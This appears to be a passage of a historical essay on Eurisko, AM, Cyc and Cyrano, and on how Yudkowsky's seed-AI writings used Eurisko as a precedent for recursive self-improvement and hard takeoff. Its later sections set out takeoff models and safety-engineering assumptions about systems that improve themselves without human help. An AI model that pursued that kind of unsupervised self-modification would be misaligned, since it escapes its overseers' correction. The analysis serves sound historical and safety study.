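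### A new vocabulary for every field

A set of slots that suits one subject may not suit the next. In the 1983 conference paper, quoted in the blog post *Doug Lenat* (2023), Lenat and Brown called finding an appropriate representation "just as serious a contributor to the bottleneck" in building large AI programs as getting knowledge from people into the machine. They wanted Eurisko to extend its own set of slots as it entered new fields, so that its representation would stay natural.

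In practice, people did much of this work. Lenat's group added the Traveller war game's 146 units and two new kinds of If slot, one for running simulations and one for deciding when to stop them. Lenat wrote that the way Eurisko drew rules from its simulated battles was not new. He attributed the method's apparent power to a representation that suited rules in general, design rules in particular, and rules for designing Traveller ships most of all.

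Eurisko did some of the work itself. One heuristic looked for slots that held, on average, at least three times as many entries as other slots, and proposed dividing them. Others suggested ways to sort the entries, such as by format or by use. Eurisko divided the overcrowded Parts slot for circuits this way. Later it proposed dividing a slot for terminals, the points where a circuit connects to others, in a way that separated inputs from possible outputs. In mathematics, it found that new functions often turned out to be constant, to return their input unchanged, or to be the same as the function they came from. It created an If slot for each case.

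Lenat considered this one of the most important things Eurisko could do in the long run, but it happened rarely. Also, the entries in Parts already had recognizably different formats for gates, wires and doped regions. Eurisko did well to detect this, but it was sorting entries by distinctions already present in the notation. Inventing a good notation for a field where nobody has yet made those distinctions is much harder.

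### Haase's condition: every generation has to stay usable

Haase accepted Lenat and Brown's analysis but thought it incomplete. He called the close match between notation and meaning "tightness". He pointed out that a discovery program keeps changing the language it searches in, because each new concept becomes a term in later definitions. The language therefore has to be tight at the start and stay tight through every generation of concepts the program adds.

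An example with invented numbers shows how a program could start well and still run down. Suppose that it has 100 concepts and tries four edits on each. If half the edits give a usable concept, the next generation has 200. Now suppose that the new concepts suit the program's methods less well, so that the success rate halves with every generation:

| Generation | Success rate | New usable concepts, if the rate halves | New usable concepts, if it stays at 50% |
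|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 25% | 200 | 400 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 100 | 800 |
| 4 | 6.25% | 25 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 3.125% | about 3 | 3,200 |

The feedback factor k is four times the success rate, so here it falls from 2 to about 0.1. Someone who saw only the first generation could not tell the two programs apart.

Haase turned this idea into two requirements, modularity and consistency. Modularity means that the program must explicitly record whatever it detects, so that later steps can use it. To meet the consistency requirement, the program must produce concepts that its own methods can work on. In 1987, Haase combined the two into one requirement, "closure".

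Many of AM's heuristics met the requirement. One created a new concept for the overlap when a concept shared only some of its examples with another. AM found that some collections of factors are pairs, created a concept for them, and so arrived at the prime numbers. It could then use the primes like any other class. It restricted addition to primes, which led it to propose Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

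CANONIZE failed on both counts. The test for equal length sorts all lists into groups by length. AM used this fact to find its function, but it never recorded the groups as concepts. The numbers it produced were strings of identical Ts, which lacked the variety CANONIZE relied on. For example, reordering (T T T) changes nothing. Haase concluded that CANONIZE's first success had made it obsolete.

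Cyrano was meant to store each group as a concept, such as the class of all lists with five elements. It would then carry the operations on lists over to the groups, so that joining lists would automatically become addition. Haase hoped it could later group the numbers themselves, as in clock arithmetic, where 1 and 13 count as the same hour.

Lenat had relied on Eurisko's heuristics to improve one another, but Haase preferred to build consistency into the program's design. He thought Eurisko had ended up close to his own position, because its heuristics for creating concepts had come to rely on properties found in almost every field. But he did not think closure was enough. The number of possible definitions grows so fast that a program has to keep improving how it chooses among them. With 100 concepts and one way to combine any two, there are up to 10,000 new combinations in the first round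 and roughly 100 million in the second.

Haase's account explains why AM could do well at first and then stall, and it identifies CANONIZE as the procedure to repair, but he had not shown that the repair worked. Cyrano was still unfinished in 1987, and he mostly described what its improved version of CANONIZE would do. He also wrote that Cyrano had not advanced far enough to show how a program should choose between possible new concepts.

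### Explanations without experiments

Haase praised Lenat for returning to AM's failures at all, which he considered unusual in AI. The same year, the computer scientist Tom Dietterich was harsher. In *Lenat's AM program* (Dietterich 1987), a message to an online AI digest, he called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to find out why it succeeded and failed. Both had a point, because Lenat did follow up on AM, but he did so by building a new program. He changed the heuristics, the representation and the control structure together, so the new program's results could not show which change mattered.

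Dietterich counted three explanations from Lenat and his co-authors, none of which had been rigorously tested. The first was heuristics, the second was representation, and the third, from Lenat's 1987 paper with Edward Feigenbaum, was the lack of a vast stock of everyday knowledge.

Dietterich was testing a fourth explanation, that AM's operations for creating concepts generated a space already dense in interesting mathematics. If so, a blind search with those operations would take more computation than AM's guided search, but not exponentially more. The Lisp notation would hardly matter either, because according to Dietterich AM very rarely used mutation. This contradicts Lenat and Brown, who saw successful mutation as the main thing to explain.

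Dietterich cited early evidence from Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon. Shen's program applied a set of operators by brute force and rediscovered addition, multiplication, division, logarithms and several other operations, without editing the internal code of its starting concepts. This shows that a program can reach these concepts without mutating Lisp definitions, but not how AM reached them. Shen also had to choose the operators, and a good choice of operators may help a program in the same way as a good notation.

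Haase's count of steps partly supports Dietterich. He noted that multiplication was one step from AM's starting point, and that the operation of finding a number's divisors was only five steps away. An exhaustive search would eventually have found both. Haase thought AM's real achievement was to define numbers and primes along the way and to notice that primes were interesting. Dietterich's list of Shen's rediscoveries contains only operations, and no concept like primes, so it gives little evidence about whether a blind search could replace AM's judgment of what was interesting.

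Each explanation suggests an experiment that changes one thing and keeps the rest of AM the same:

| Explanation of AM's success or failure | Experiment | Expected result if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristics guided the search (Lenat's thesis) | Remove the heuristics that choose tasks | AM finds far fewer good concepts |
| Lisp suits mathematics (Lenat and Brown) | Write the same concepts in a clumsier notation | Most edits become useless |
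| New concepts must stay usable (Haase) | Repair only CANONIZE | AM gets well beyond its old limit |
| The operators generate many good concepts (Dietterich) | Apply the same operators blindly | The search costs more but finds most of the same concepts |
| AM lacked everyday knowledge (Lenat by 1987) | Add the knowledge and change nothing else | AM starts making discoveries again |

More than one of these experiments could succeed, since AM may have needed both good heuristics and a good notation. By the end of 1987, nobody had settled the question with such experiments.

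### Architecture or knowledge

If progress depends on representation, that might support the view that architecture matters most, because the scheme of units and slots is part of a system's architecture. Lenat reported that Eurisko's edits worked much better after he divided its heuristics into smaller pieces, without adding any knowledge about ships or circuits. If he was right, the program's design had been limiting its progress.

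But the vocabulary that fills the scheme depends on content. To give circuits separate slots for gates and doped regions, someone has to know that circuits contain both and that the difference matters. Lenat made a related point when he advised against testing discovery programs in mature fields, where people have already worked out a good way to represent what they know. On this view, a good representation stores the results of earlier discoveries, so starting with one makes discovery much easier and the program's success misleading.

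Lenat's 1983 paper contains other signs that knowledge mattered. Few of Eurisko's rules for very general methods, such as generating possibilities and testing them, ever produced a useful result. Lenat found it more efficient to give the program a specific heuristic for a new situation. Eurisko also had few heuristics about people and learned only simple things about its users. This did not surprise Lenat, because the program lacked a deep model of its users' psychology.

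The importance of representation therefore does not by itself favour either side. It matters more whether a program can use one general method to build a good vocabulary for any new field. If it can, improving that method would help it in every field, and progress might be fast once someone found the method. Yudkowsky later attributed Eurisko's plateau to a lack of insight, which fits this possibility. If no such method exists, each field needs its own terms and distinctions, built up over a long time, and progress in one field will help less in the others. Eurisko created some useful slots, but too few, and with too much human preparation, to show which possibility is right.

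If Dietterich was right about AM, the case for representation is weaker, but Lenat could still be right that slots made heuristics easier to improve, even if he and Brown were wrong about why AM succeeded in mathematics. The evidence for the claim about slots is Lenat's own account of using Eurisko. By 1987 he had stopped treating representation as the main obstacle and was putting his effort into Cyc.

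## Cyc from 1984: the plan to write down common sense, and its results

Lenat's case for Cyc began with an estimate of how AM had run out of discoveries. According to Yuxi Liu, in *Cyc* (2025), a history of the project that draws on old papers, talks and press reports, Lenat thought each of AM's discoveries depended on about 24 heuristics, and each heuristic had a part in about 24 discoveries. The two totals must then be equal:

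discoveries × 24 = heuristics × 24

So a program with 250 heuristics would make about 250 discoveries and stop. Eurisko could make new heuristics, but the heuristics it used to make them also stopped being useful after a dozen or so uses. Lenat concluded that adding a layer of heuristics about heuristics only delayed the point at which the program stopped. On a more generous estimate, a hundred of these might lead to a thousand heuristics and then ten thousand new rules, but after that the program would need a person's help again. These figures were averages over runs that had already stalled, so they describe the stall but don't explain why a heuristic stops being useful.

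Lenat thought people keep having ideas because they know about so many different things. A doctor can think of an infection as an enemy and try to encircle it with antibiotics, but only if he knows something about warfare. Eurisko occasionally applied an idea from one field to another. It had learned from circuits that symmetry is desirable, so it later made its Traveller fleets symmetrical. But it had only a few fields to borrow from.

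Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, turned this into a general theory. Their Knowledge Principle was that a program must know a great deal about its world to perform a complex task well. Their Breadth Hypothesis was that, in an unexpected situation, it must also be able to fall back on more general knowledge or draw analogies to distant fields. They expected a system's behavior to change qualitatively once it passed certain thresholds of knowledge. In a longer 1991 version, they also claimed that intelligence needs no sophisticated, undiscovered control structure. The plan for Cyc depended on this claim, because entering facts would not help much if the missing part was an undiscovered design.

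Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, argued that the program had to start with facts entered by hand because "learning occurs at the fringe of what one already knows", and reading has the same limitation. In "the box is in the pen", the pen is an enclosure, but in "the pen is in the box" it is probably for writing. People can tell because they know the usual sizes of boxes and pens. A program without that knowledge misreads the sentences, so it can't easily get the knowledge by reading. Lenat's solution was to "prime the pump" with a million handwritten axioms.

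A small model makes the idea of a crossover more exact. Suppose that people enter h assertions a year, and that the system learns r assertions a year for each one it already has. If it has K assertions, it gains

h + rK

in a year, and its own learning overtakes hand entry once K is larger than h / r. With invented values of 100,000 for h and 0.1 for r, this happens at a million assertions. If r is 0.01, it happens at ten million. Lenat expected r to stay close to zero until the system knew enough to read, and then to rise sharply. The plan therefore depended on the size of r and on where the rise would come, and in 1984 both were guesses.

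### The stages and their dates

By 1983 Lenat had decided that someone would have to write out common knowledge fact by fact. He consulted Marvin Minsky of MIT and the computer scientist Alan Kay, and estimated that the work would take twenty years and tens of millions of dollars. He put his chance of success at 10 to 20 percent, according to a magazine profile excerpted in Afflictor's *It Was Just Barely Doable*. In 1984 he started work at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas.

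The group published its first plan in 1985. In the first three years, staff would encode 400 encyclopedia articles, one of each kind. By 1993 they would encode 30,000, mostly by copying and editing similar articles. They would then apply Cyc to AI problems and commercial work. Most articles were a single paragraph, which took about a day to encode. The group estimated that the work would take 150 person-years, or seven and a half years for a staff of twenty.

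They soon decided to encode the knowledge that the articles left out because readers already had it, instead of the text itself. Cyc needed that knowledge to understand the articles. One of Lenat's early tests was a pair of sentences: "Napoleon died in 1821. Wellington was greatly saddened." Understanding them requires knowing about death, war and France, and knowing that a man may be sad when an old enemy dies.

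The mature plan had three stages. People would enter common sense by hand until Cyc could learn mainly by reading and conversation. Cyc would then read until it reached the edge of human knowledge. Finally, it would make its own discoveries by running experiments.

The group expected to need about a million concepts because several rough estimates came out near that number. Liu reports that Minsky's estimate assumed a person learns four new concepts an hour over 200,000 waking hours between birth and age 21. But 21 years contain only about 184,000 hours, including sleep, so the estimates agreed less well than they appeared to.

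In 1990, Lenat and Ramanathan Guha, his co-author on the main book about Cyc, wrote that another ten to fifty million entries would probably be enough for general intelligence, including the ability to learn at school. They thought superhuman intelligence might require "quite a bit more". Yuret quoted the passage in a review of the project.

The expected date of the crossover slipped several times. The 1995 row in this table comes from Lenat's article, and the other rows come from Liu's history.

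| Year | Size of Cyc | Expectation |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Just begun | Hand entry of 30,000 articles finished by 1993 |
| 1991 | Not given | Reading overtakes hand entry in 1994 or 1995, at about 10 million facts |
| 1995 | About 1 million axioms | High hopes for language understanding and machine learning within ten years |
| 2001 | 1.5 million assertions | As much as a typical person knows by 2007 (100 million assertions), all that humanity knows by 2011, then experiments |
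| 2015 | 15 million assertions | The pump is 95% primed |

Lenat's 2001 forecast relied on volunteers. He hoped that people on the internet would add ten million assertions in 2002 alone, and his company released part of the system, OpenCyc, to attract them. They added far fewer. Lenat's threshold changed as well as the date, from 10 million facts in 1991 to 100 million in 2001, and later to a little above 15 million. He may have meant different things by these figures, but he had no independent way to tell how much knowledge was enough.

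### Assertions, contexts and modules

Cyc started with units and slots like Eurisko's. Slots work well for statements like "Austin is in Texas", but they are awkward for "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", or for what one country believes another wants. Around 1990 the group moved to a language they called CycL, based on predicate calculus, the branch of logic that deals with objects and the relations between them. They had to re-enter the existing knowledge by hand.

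CycL treats an event as an object. To record that John gave Mary a book, Cyc creates an object for the act of giving and attaches separate statements about who gave, who received and what changed hands. Someone can later add that it happened in August, or in a library, without changing the form of the earlier statements.

Most assertions in Cyc are true only by default. One of Lenat's examples is that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, which is wrong during heart surgery. His group first gave each assertion a numerical degree of certainty, but staff invented digits in the fourth or fifth decimal place to make one rule slightly stronger than another, so the group dropped most of the numbers. Cyc instead collects arguments for and against a conclusion and compares them, sometimes using assertions that one thing is likelier than another.

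Cyc keeps inconsistent beliefs apart by assigning each assertion to a context, which its builders called a microtheory. "There are no vampires" belongs in a context for ordinary life, and "vampires hunt at night" in one for a novel. Each context has its own assumptions, such as that there is enough light to see by. When Cyc uses an assertion from one context in another, it must also bring along any assumptions the two don't share. Contexts let many people work on different subjects without making everything consistent. But ResearchCyc, a version for researchers, had over 20,000 microtheories by 2010, and even a trained ontologist could need several minutes to choose the right one for a new assertion.

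A logical language this expressive makes inference slow. Lenat gave up completeness, the guarantee that the system will find every conclusion that follows, and added specialized inference modules that each handle one kind of problem quickly. Cyc had 2 such modules in 1986, 20 by 1990 and eventually more than 1,100. The modules share partial results through a common workspace. The most general module was so slow that the whole system ran faster without it, and in 2010 the group turned it off permanently.

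Staff often built these modules after Cyc ran out of time on a problem. They asked an expert how he would have solved it, and wrote his shortcuts into the system as assertions or as a new module. Creating a thousand special reasoning procedures took a lot of design work, which counts somewhat against the claim that only knowledge was missing, though Lenat could describe the procedures as more knowledge in a faster form.

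### From assertions to an answer

Suppose someone asks Cyc whether Fred was asleep during an event the system has labelled Event7. The example is invented and the notation simplified, but Lenat listed the second assertion in 1995.

| No. | In English | In simplified notation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Having lunch is a kind of eating | (kind-of Lunch Eating) |
| 2 | You have to be awake to eat | (implies (and (is-a ?e Eating) (done-by ?e ?p)) (awake-during ?p ?e)) |
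| 3 | Nobody is awake and asleep at once | (exclusive Awake Asleep) |
| 4 | Event7 was a lunch | (is-a Event7 Lunch) |
| 5 | Fred was the person having it | (done-by Event7 Fred) |

The terms ?e and ?p are variables, which can stand for any event and any person. Cyc can work backward from the question:

- By assertion 3, Fred was not asleep if he was awake.
- By assertion 2, he was awake if Event7 was a case of eating and he was the one who did it.
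- Assertions 4 and 1 together establish that Event7 was a case of eating.
- Assertion 5 establishes that Fred did it.

The answer is therefore no, and Cyc can print the chain of assertions as its justification. Different modules may handle different steps. One might deal only with categories that exclude each other, and another only with whether one category is a kind of another.

The conclusion holds by default. If Fred was a hospital patient whose "lunch" came through a feeding tube, he could have been asleep. Cyc could allow for this only if someone had entered tube feeding as an exception, or had entered enough facts for Cyc to infer it. In an early failure of this kind, Cyc concluded that a bronze statue would still be a statue after someone melted it. Staff had entered the fact that bronze remains bronze when it melts, but nobody had thought to add that a statue has to keep its shape.

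### The reviews of 1993

In 1993 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published a set of reviews of Lenat and Guha's book. Several reviewers doubted its central premise. Robert Neches questioned whether a lack of explicit knowledge was holding AI back. Drew McDermott wrote that Lenat and Guha could not make AI's problems disappear by "burying them under a truckload of frames". Frames are records much like Eurisko's units. He meant that if nobody knows how to represent time or causation properly, a million statements about them will repeat the same mistakes.

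Elkan and Greiner (1993), in *Book Review*, asked how anyone could check claims about Cyc's performance. Greiner, a co-author of RLL, knew Lenat's methods well. The problem was serious because the project's forecast included a threshold, and until Cyc reached it, its builders could explain any failure by saying that it did not know enough yet.

Guha and Lenat replied in the same issue, in a paper that the bibliography dblp lists as 26 pages long. They maintained that the bottleneck was content. McDermott had questioned whether the content would be any good, and adding more assertions could not resolve that doubt.

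Lenat considered Cyc's foundations more or less complete and wanted to spend only 20 percent of the remaining effort on them. In *CYC*, the philosopher Jack Copeland later examined how they dealt with four old problems: the nature of substances, causation, reasoning from inconsistent beliefs, and the frame problem, which is how to represent what an action leaves unchanged. He found Lenat and Guha's solutions disappointing. Lenat's defence was that they didn't need to be elegant, because a poor choice of categories would only make the store of knowledge larger and more repetitive. For time, for example, he wanted several partial theories that together covered the common cases. His argument may hold for a choice such as how to classify trees, but it is less convincing for causation, which is involved in almost every common-sense explanation.

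### Cost and growth

Lenat wrote in 1995 that his group had spent about a hundred person-years and entered about a million axioms. Liu puts the totals for the whole project at about 2,000 person-years, $200 million and 30 million assertions by 2022. Cyc's knowledge base doubled roughly every six years.

The labour figures suggest that human work was enough to account for nearly all the growth. The group added about 10,000 assertions per person-year up to 1995 and an average of about 15,000 from then until 2022, so people became a little more productive, and far more of their time went into the project. In the model above, a system that learned by itself would also double at regular intervals, and a doubling time of six years would correspond to an r of about 0.12.

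Liu also estimates that an assertion cost about $5 between 1990 and 2010 and about 70 cents after 2015. The drop might mean that existing knowledge had begun to make new knowledge cheaper to add, or only that the work had become easier. By then the company was mostly adding material for particular clients, and business rules that somebody has already written down are easier to formalize. The $5 figure is also doubtful, because the project had cost $60 million by 2002, when it had perhaps 1.5 million assertions, or about $40 each.

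### What clients used it for

Lenat's group left MCC in the mid-1990s and formed a company, Cycorp, which earned much of its early income from US government agencies. In 2005 Lenat told MIT Technology Review, for its article *Cycorp*, that perhaps half of the funding moved the project in the direction it needed to go.

Liu found only two applications that the company had described in detail. One, which ran from 2004 to 2008, was a database of terrorists and their attacks. The other answered researchers' questions about heart patients at the Cleveland Clinic. In both, users typed a question in fairly formal English, Cyc offered possible interpretations of the question's parts, and the users clicked on the ones they meant.

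Lenat's best evidence that general knowledge was useful comes from the clinic project. He said in a 2019 presentation that the project needed 120,000 new assertions, about 0.5 percent of the total, and that 95 percent of the assertions Cyc used to answer the clinic's questions were already in the system. If so, his staff did not have to start over for each new field, unlike the builders of ordinary expert systems. But he did not compare Cyc with a system built only for the clinic, so it is unclear how many of the older assertions such a system would have needed.

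By 2016 Lenat was describing Cyc as essentially done, apart from specialized knowledge. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years’ Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported on its commercial launch. When searching for insider dealing, for example, Cyc could infer that two people probably knew each other because they had once sat together. That inference requires some knowledge about people, but an ordinary expert system could include the same rule.

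Outsiders had little other evidence. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, both sympathetic to symbolic AI, complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained or could do. Some anonymous former employees wrote online that much of its output on client projects came from algorithms that programmers had written specifically for those projects, and that Lenat did not always know this. Liu calls these accounts unverified rumors. If they are true, even the successful projects are weak evidence for common-sense reasoning.

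### Reading and discovery

Cyc did acquire some ability to handle English. In 1994 Guha and Lenat reported that it could parse about 75 percent of the sentences in news stories from a typical issue of *USA Today*, and could translate most of those into CycL when it knew all the proper names. In 2006 Cycorp described a system that searched for new facts and checked them against what Cyc already contained. Human reviewers judged about half of the resulting sentences correct. At that rate a person still has to review every sentence, because accepting them unchecked would fill the knowledge base with errors.

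A result from 2009 is more favourable to Lenat. Sarjant and colleagues used simple methods, such as matching patterns in text, to find possible new facts, and used ResearchCyc to filter out those that conflicted with its existing knowledge. This enlarged its common-sense knowledge by 30 percent. The result supports Lenat's claim that knowledge helps a system acquire more knowledge, although other programs supplied the suggestions. The process ran for only one round, so, like Eurisko's two runs of H13, it can't show whether each gain would have made the next one easier.

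The process did not take off. In their last paper, published in 2023, Lenat and Marcus wrote that people still checked each axiom by hand before it went into Cyc. They named language understanding as the remaining obstacle and hoped that neural networks could do the translating. Lenat had originally expected Cyc's knowledge to solve that problem. Liu found no progress at all on the last stage, in which Cyc would make its own discoveries.

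People entered knowledge into Cyc by hand for almost forty years and built a very large store of it. The learning that was supposed to take over from hand entry never became self-sustaining. Describing Cyc as "slow progress" is therefore misleading, because it implies a rate of self-improvement that Cyc never had.

Lenat did not conclude that he had chosen the wrong method. In writings from 1991 to 2023, including a 2008 retrospective, he rejected neural networks, evolutionary programs, robots and elegant general theories of thought, usually as attempts to get a "free lunch". Liu concludes that the project failed and suspects that much of what sentences convey cannot be translated into a logical language.

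Others judged Cyc more kindly after Lenat's death in 2023. In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, Marcus credited him with being the first to try really hard to make symbolic AI work. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) called Cyc "a magnificent experiment", though he had never managed to use it himself. He thought it had at least shown the need for something beyond logic.

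It is hard to say what the experiment tested. Copeland had warned that Cyc might fail simply because the task was so difficult, which would reveal little about whether its assumptions were sound. A defender can add that contracts took up about half the effort, or that even 30 million assertions were too few, since Lenat had once asked for 100 million. Cyc also differed from Eurisko in design as well as in how much it knew. Lenat's group had replaced the slots with logic and written over a thousand inference modules, so even if Cyc had begun to learn by itself, it would have been hard to tell whether the knowledge or the new design was responsible.

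## Seed AI writing, 1999–2007: Eurisko as the precedent

Yudkowsky (1999), in *EURISKO article obtained*, called Eurisko "the current record holder in seed AI" and said it had held the record since 1982. He announced to the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology, that he had obtained Lenat's 1982 paper *The Nature of Heuristics*, which he had been looking for since he was about fourteen. He hoped to find out whether Eurisko's architecture contained any fundamental ideas that secondhand accounts had left out.

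Yudkowsky still had no access to Eurisko's source code. In an earlier message, *Re: Creative AI Shortcut?*, he had described the program's basic idea correctly but could not find out how Lenat had coded the heuristics. The day after his announcement, he wrote in *Re: EURISKO?* (Yudkowsky, 1999) that he had e-mailed Lenat without getting a reply and did not have "the 1983 article". In his 1983 papers, Lenat put representation ahead of new heuristics. Yudkowsky had therefore formed his high opinion of Eurisko before he knew much about how it worked.

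"Record holder" also stretches the term "seed AI." According to LessWrong's wiki, a seed AI rewrites its own source code without human intervention, and none is known to exist. Eurisko needed Lenat's supervision, so at most it was the closest anyone had come. The term was still in use in 2015, when Yampolskiy published the academic survey *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*.

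### An argument with Hanson in 1998

Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about Eurisko on the same list ten years before their better-known debate. Hanson thought that minds and economies grow mainly by accumulating small improvements, that people try the big, easy ones first, and that growth happens across a whole society. He asked why an isolated seed AI should find a long series of easy gains in its own design.

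Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, replied that a seed AI would improve in "sharp snaps and bottlenecks". Each gain in intelligence would either lead to enough further gains to keep the process going, or the process would stop. He expected slow progress only when people intervened or added computing power. He saw the history of AI similarly, as a few big wins among many useless failures, and counted Eurisko among the wins.

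Hanson answered that Yudkowsky was ignoring the lesson Lenat himself had drawn from Eurisko, that progress now depended on collecting many small pieces of knowledge. Yudkowsky (1998) replied in *Re: Singularity* that "Lenat's wrong" and that Cyc had failed all its major goals. He accepted that common-sense knowledge might be important, but thought it obviously could not take the form of a semantic net, a diagram of labelled concepts joined by labelled links. In his view, Lenat had succeeded with one big insight and then failed with many smaller ones.

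Hanson had also proposed a test of whether a handful of big insights accounted for most of AI's progress. If they did, someone could write them all on one page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good at AI as an expert. Yudkowsky wrote such a list, and his entry for Eurisko was that heuristics that apply to any field can also apply to heuristics, and so improve themselves. He added that a person can state the central idea of general relativity in two sentences and still need years to understand it.

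The entry for Eurisko supports Hanson's side more than Yudkowsky's. Lenat had the idea in Yudkowsky's sentence from the beginning, but it began to work only after he had spent years dividing his heuristics into slots. A programmer who knew only that sentence would have had to repeat that work.

Yudkowsky also tried to say mathematically why a seed AI would differ from everything that had come before it. If y is a system's ability and y′ is the rate at which it grows, then for human intelligence the rate depended on something outside the system:

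y′ = P(evolution)

For a seed AI it depends on the system's own ability:

y′ = P(y)

The second equation does not guarantee a takeoff. To take two invented examples, ability grows exponentially forever if P(y) = 0.1y, but if P(y) = 0.1y(1 − y/10), it grows almost as fast at first and then levels off at 10, as Eurisko's may have done at a much lower level. Yudkowsky said he used the equation only to show what was wrong with analogies to human history, and that he would bet all his worldly possessions that a real AI would not follow it. He based his forecast instead on his own design for a seed AI, in which the main gap was "symbol formation", or how the system would form its concepts. He expected the next bottleneck to be the ability to design architectures.

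### A bounded design and unlimited content

Yudkowsky worked out this design in *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, which served as the background to *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a near-book-length work on how to make such a system benevolent. In the latter, he used the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in forming memories, to distinguish architecture from content. Genes hold a limited amount of information about how to wire the hippocampus, which then stores a lifetime of memories. Designers can therefore hope to solve the bounded problem of architecture, whereas content is endless.

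Yudkowsky wanted people to work on the design so that the system could acquire the content itself, which is nearly the reverse of Lenat's plan for Cyc. He did not think experience alone would be enough, and complained that AI had already seen too many attempts to pour experience into a framework and hope for general intelligence.

*Creating Friendly AI* also has two columns of cautious assumptions about takeoff, one for forecasting and one for safety engineering. A cautious forecaster assumes that self-improvement can't take off until the AI has nearly human intelligence, and that the takeoff lasts months or years. A cautious safety engineer assumes that a self-modifying system without general intelligence can start an open-ended process, and that it reaches superintelligence in weeks or hours. The engineer's assumptions allow for more than is expected, just as a bridge is designed to carry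 far more traffic than anyone expects. Yudkowsky said separately that he thought a very fast takeoff was the most likely outcome.

Eurisko was a self-modifying system without general intelligence, and it did not start an open-ended process. One failure can't show that no such system ever will, so the assumption may still be a sensible safety margin. But the failure gives some reason not to treat the assumption as a forecast. Yudkowsky himself doubted that any amount of programming or training could give the first system structures that would survive the takeoff if that system was too stupid.

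*Milestones for GISAI*, an August 2001 message named after *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, describes three stages. In the first, the system modifies itself unintelligently while it moves toward general intelligence. Eurisko never got past this stage. In the second, the system uses general intelligence to understand and change its own design. In the third, its skills, particularly in design, reach human level, or it gets more computing power. A hard takeoff begins once the AI needs no significant further human help and will not stop improving before it passes human intelligence.

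### Five levels, and why top-level rules run out

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky 2002, published in a book in 2007) described intelligence as a "supersystem" of many specialized parts that depend on one another, and sorted those parts into five levels. The last column of the table shows where Eurisko roughly fits in this scheme.

| Level | Role | Nearest equivalent in Eurisko |
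|---|---|---|
| Code | What the programmers write | Lisp and the main loop |
| Sensory modalities | Supply experience, as the visual cortex does | None; people typed in the descriptions and simulators |
| Concepts | Draw on experience in the modalities | Units and their slots |
| Thoughts | Combine concepts into structures | Single heuristics and the tasks they suggest |
| Deliberation | Links thoughts into sequences | Working through the agenda |

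Eurisko could not form the concept of a ship or of armour from experience, and Lenat typed both in. Its heuristics could change the rules about armour, and it could sometimes add a slot, but it could not improve how it recognized armour, because it had no process for recognizing it. A program like this can eventually use up the good rules that its concepts allow.

The paper's account of evolution suggests a second reason for running out. Evolution has no foresight, so each step has to be useful when it happens. Yudkowsky's example is an eye that needs five genes. If each gene occurs independently in 20% of a population, the chance that an individual has all five is

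0.2⁵ = 1/3,125

which is too rare for natural selection to favour the combination. Evolution gets around this by making one part common before it adds the next. A human engineer can plan several parts together, even if none of them is any use alone.

Eurisko mostly changed one slot at a time and kept what scored well. A better way to form concepts might help only if the program also had a new kind of memory and a new way of choosing tasks. Each of these changes by itself would then slow the program down or break it, so the change would lose worth and disappear. Eurisko could still find improvements that helped on their own, but it would stall once it had found them.

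This explanation is compatible with Lenat's, which was that Eurisko failed when it tried to change its own control code because it knew too little about programming. To make several changes that work together, a program needs to know how its parts interact, so this kind of foresight may be largely a matter of knowledge.

Yudkowsky wanted a seed AI to start with crude versions of all the necessary parts, which its programmers had designed to fit together. He called the result an "imbecilic mind", but expected its intelligence to immediately become a tool for building the rest. That last step is the weak point, because Eurisko could also use its abilities to build more of them, as the two runs of H13 showed, and it still stopped improving. The general argument for a supersystem does not establish how capable the first version must be to avoid this.

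### What the 2002 paper took from Eurisko and Cyc

In the same paper, Yudkowsky wrote that AM and Eurisko had used fundamental design patterns to get unprecedented results. Citing Ritchie and Hanna, he granted that the results were controversial and perhaps "mildly exaggerated". He was surprised that hardly anyone had reused the patterns, especially the heuristics that modified themselves. Even a much simpler program could have used them to adjust its settings.

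He blamed "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain intelligence as a few equations explain motion. Such researchers test each idea as the whole answer and discard it when it falls short. He thought they had treated Eurisko as a failed or rival theory instead of keeping it as a useful part of the answer. He also guessed at a more practical reason, that the source code was not open and nobody could rebuild the system quickly.

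The practical reason seems more likely, given how long Lenat took to get the slots right. Yudkowsky also somewhat overstated the neglect of Eurisko, since Haase had built on it with Cyrano. Cyc began with Eurisko's units and slots but not its self-modification, although Yudkowsky wrote that even Cyc apparently did not reuse Eurisko's ideas.

Yudkowsky's opinion of symbolic knowledge had not softened since 1998. He called semantic nets "poisonous to AI research" because a project that adopts one can write its knowledge on paper, and so never has to build anything like a hippocampus to form memories or a sense of sight to form mental images. The objection also applies to Cyc's method, although by then Cyc used a logical language much richer than a semantic net. It doesn't refute Lenat's claim about how much knowledge AI needs, because a system with all five levels might still need to know tens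 of millions of things.

### Hall and the bootstrap fallacy

*Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) began with Alan Turing's estimate that sixty programmers would need fifty years to write an adult mind, and his suggestion to write a child's mind and educate it instead. Hall calculated that the education would take less than 1% as much work. But after half a century, AI researchers still had no program that could learn and grow as a child does.

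Many researchers concluded that no machine could improve itself without limit, and called the belief that one could the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall agreed that the record supported them. Self-improvement was on the agenda of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI got its name. In 1958 John McCarthy proposed the Advice Taker, a program that inspired a lot of work on logic but never learned in the general way he had intended. Later programs either learned from experience, but only within an area their makers had fixed, or were general but "learned" only when someone programmed them.

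Hall noted that people who invoke the bootstrap fallacy mention AM and Eurisko most often, and found this ironic, since these two had come closest to succeeding. He referred readers to Lenat and Brown's paper for why the programs stopped making progress, but that paper is better evidence about AM than about Eurisko. Hall also saw the same limit in genetic programming, which evolves programs by mutation and selection, because the search becomes too large before the results become very complex.

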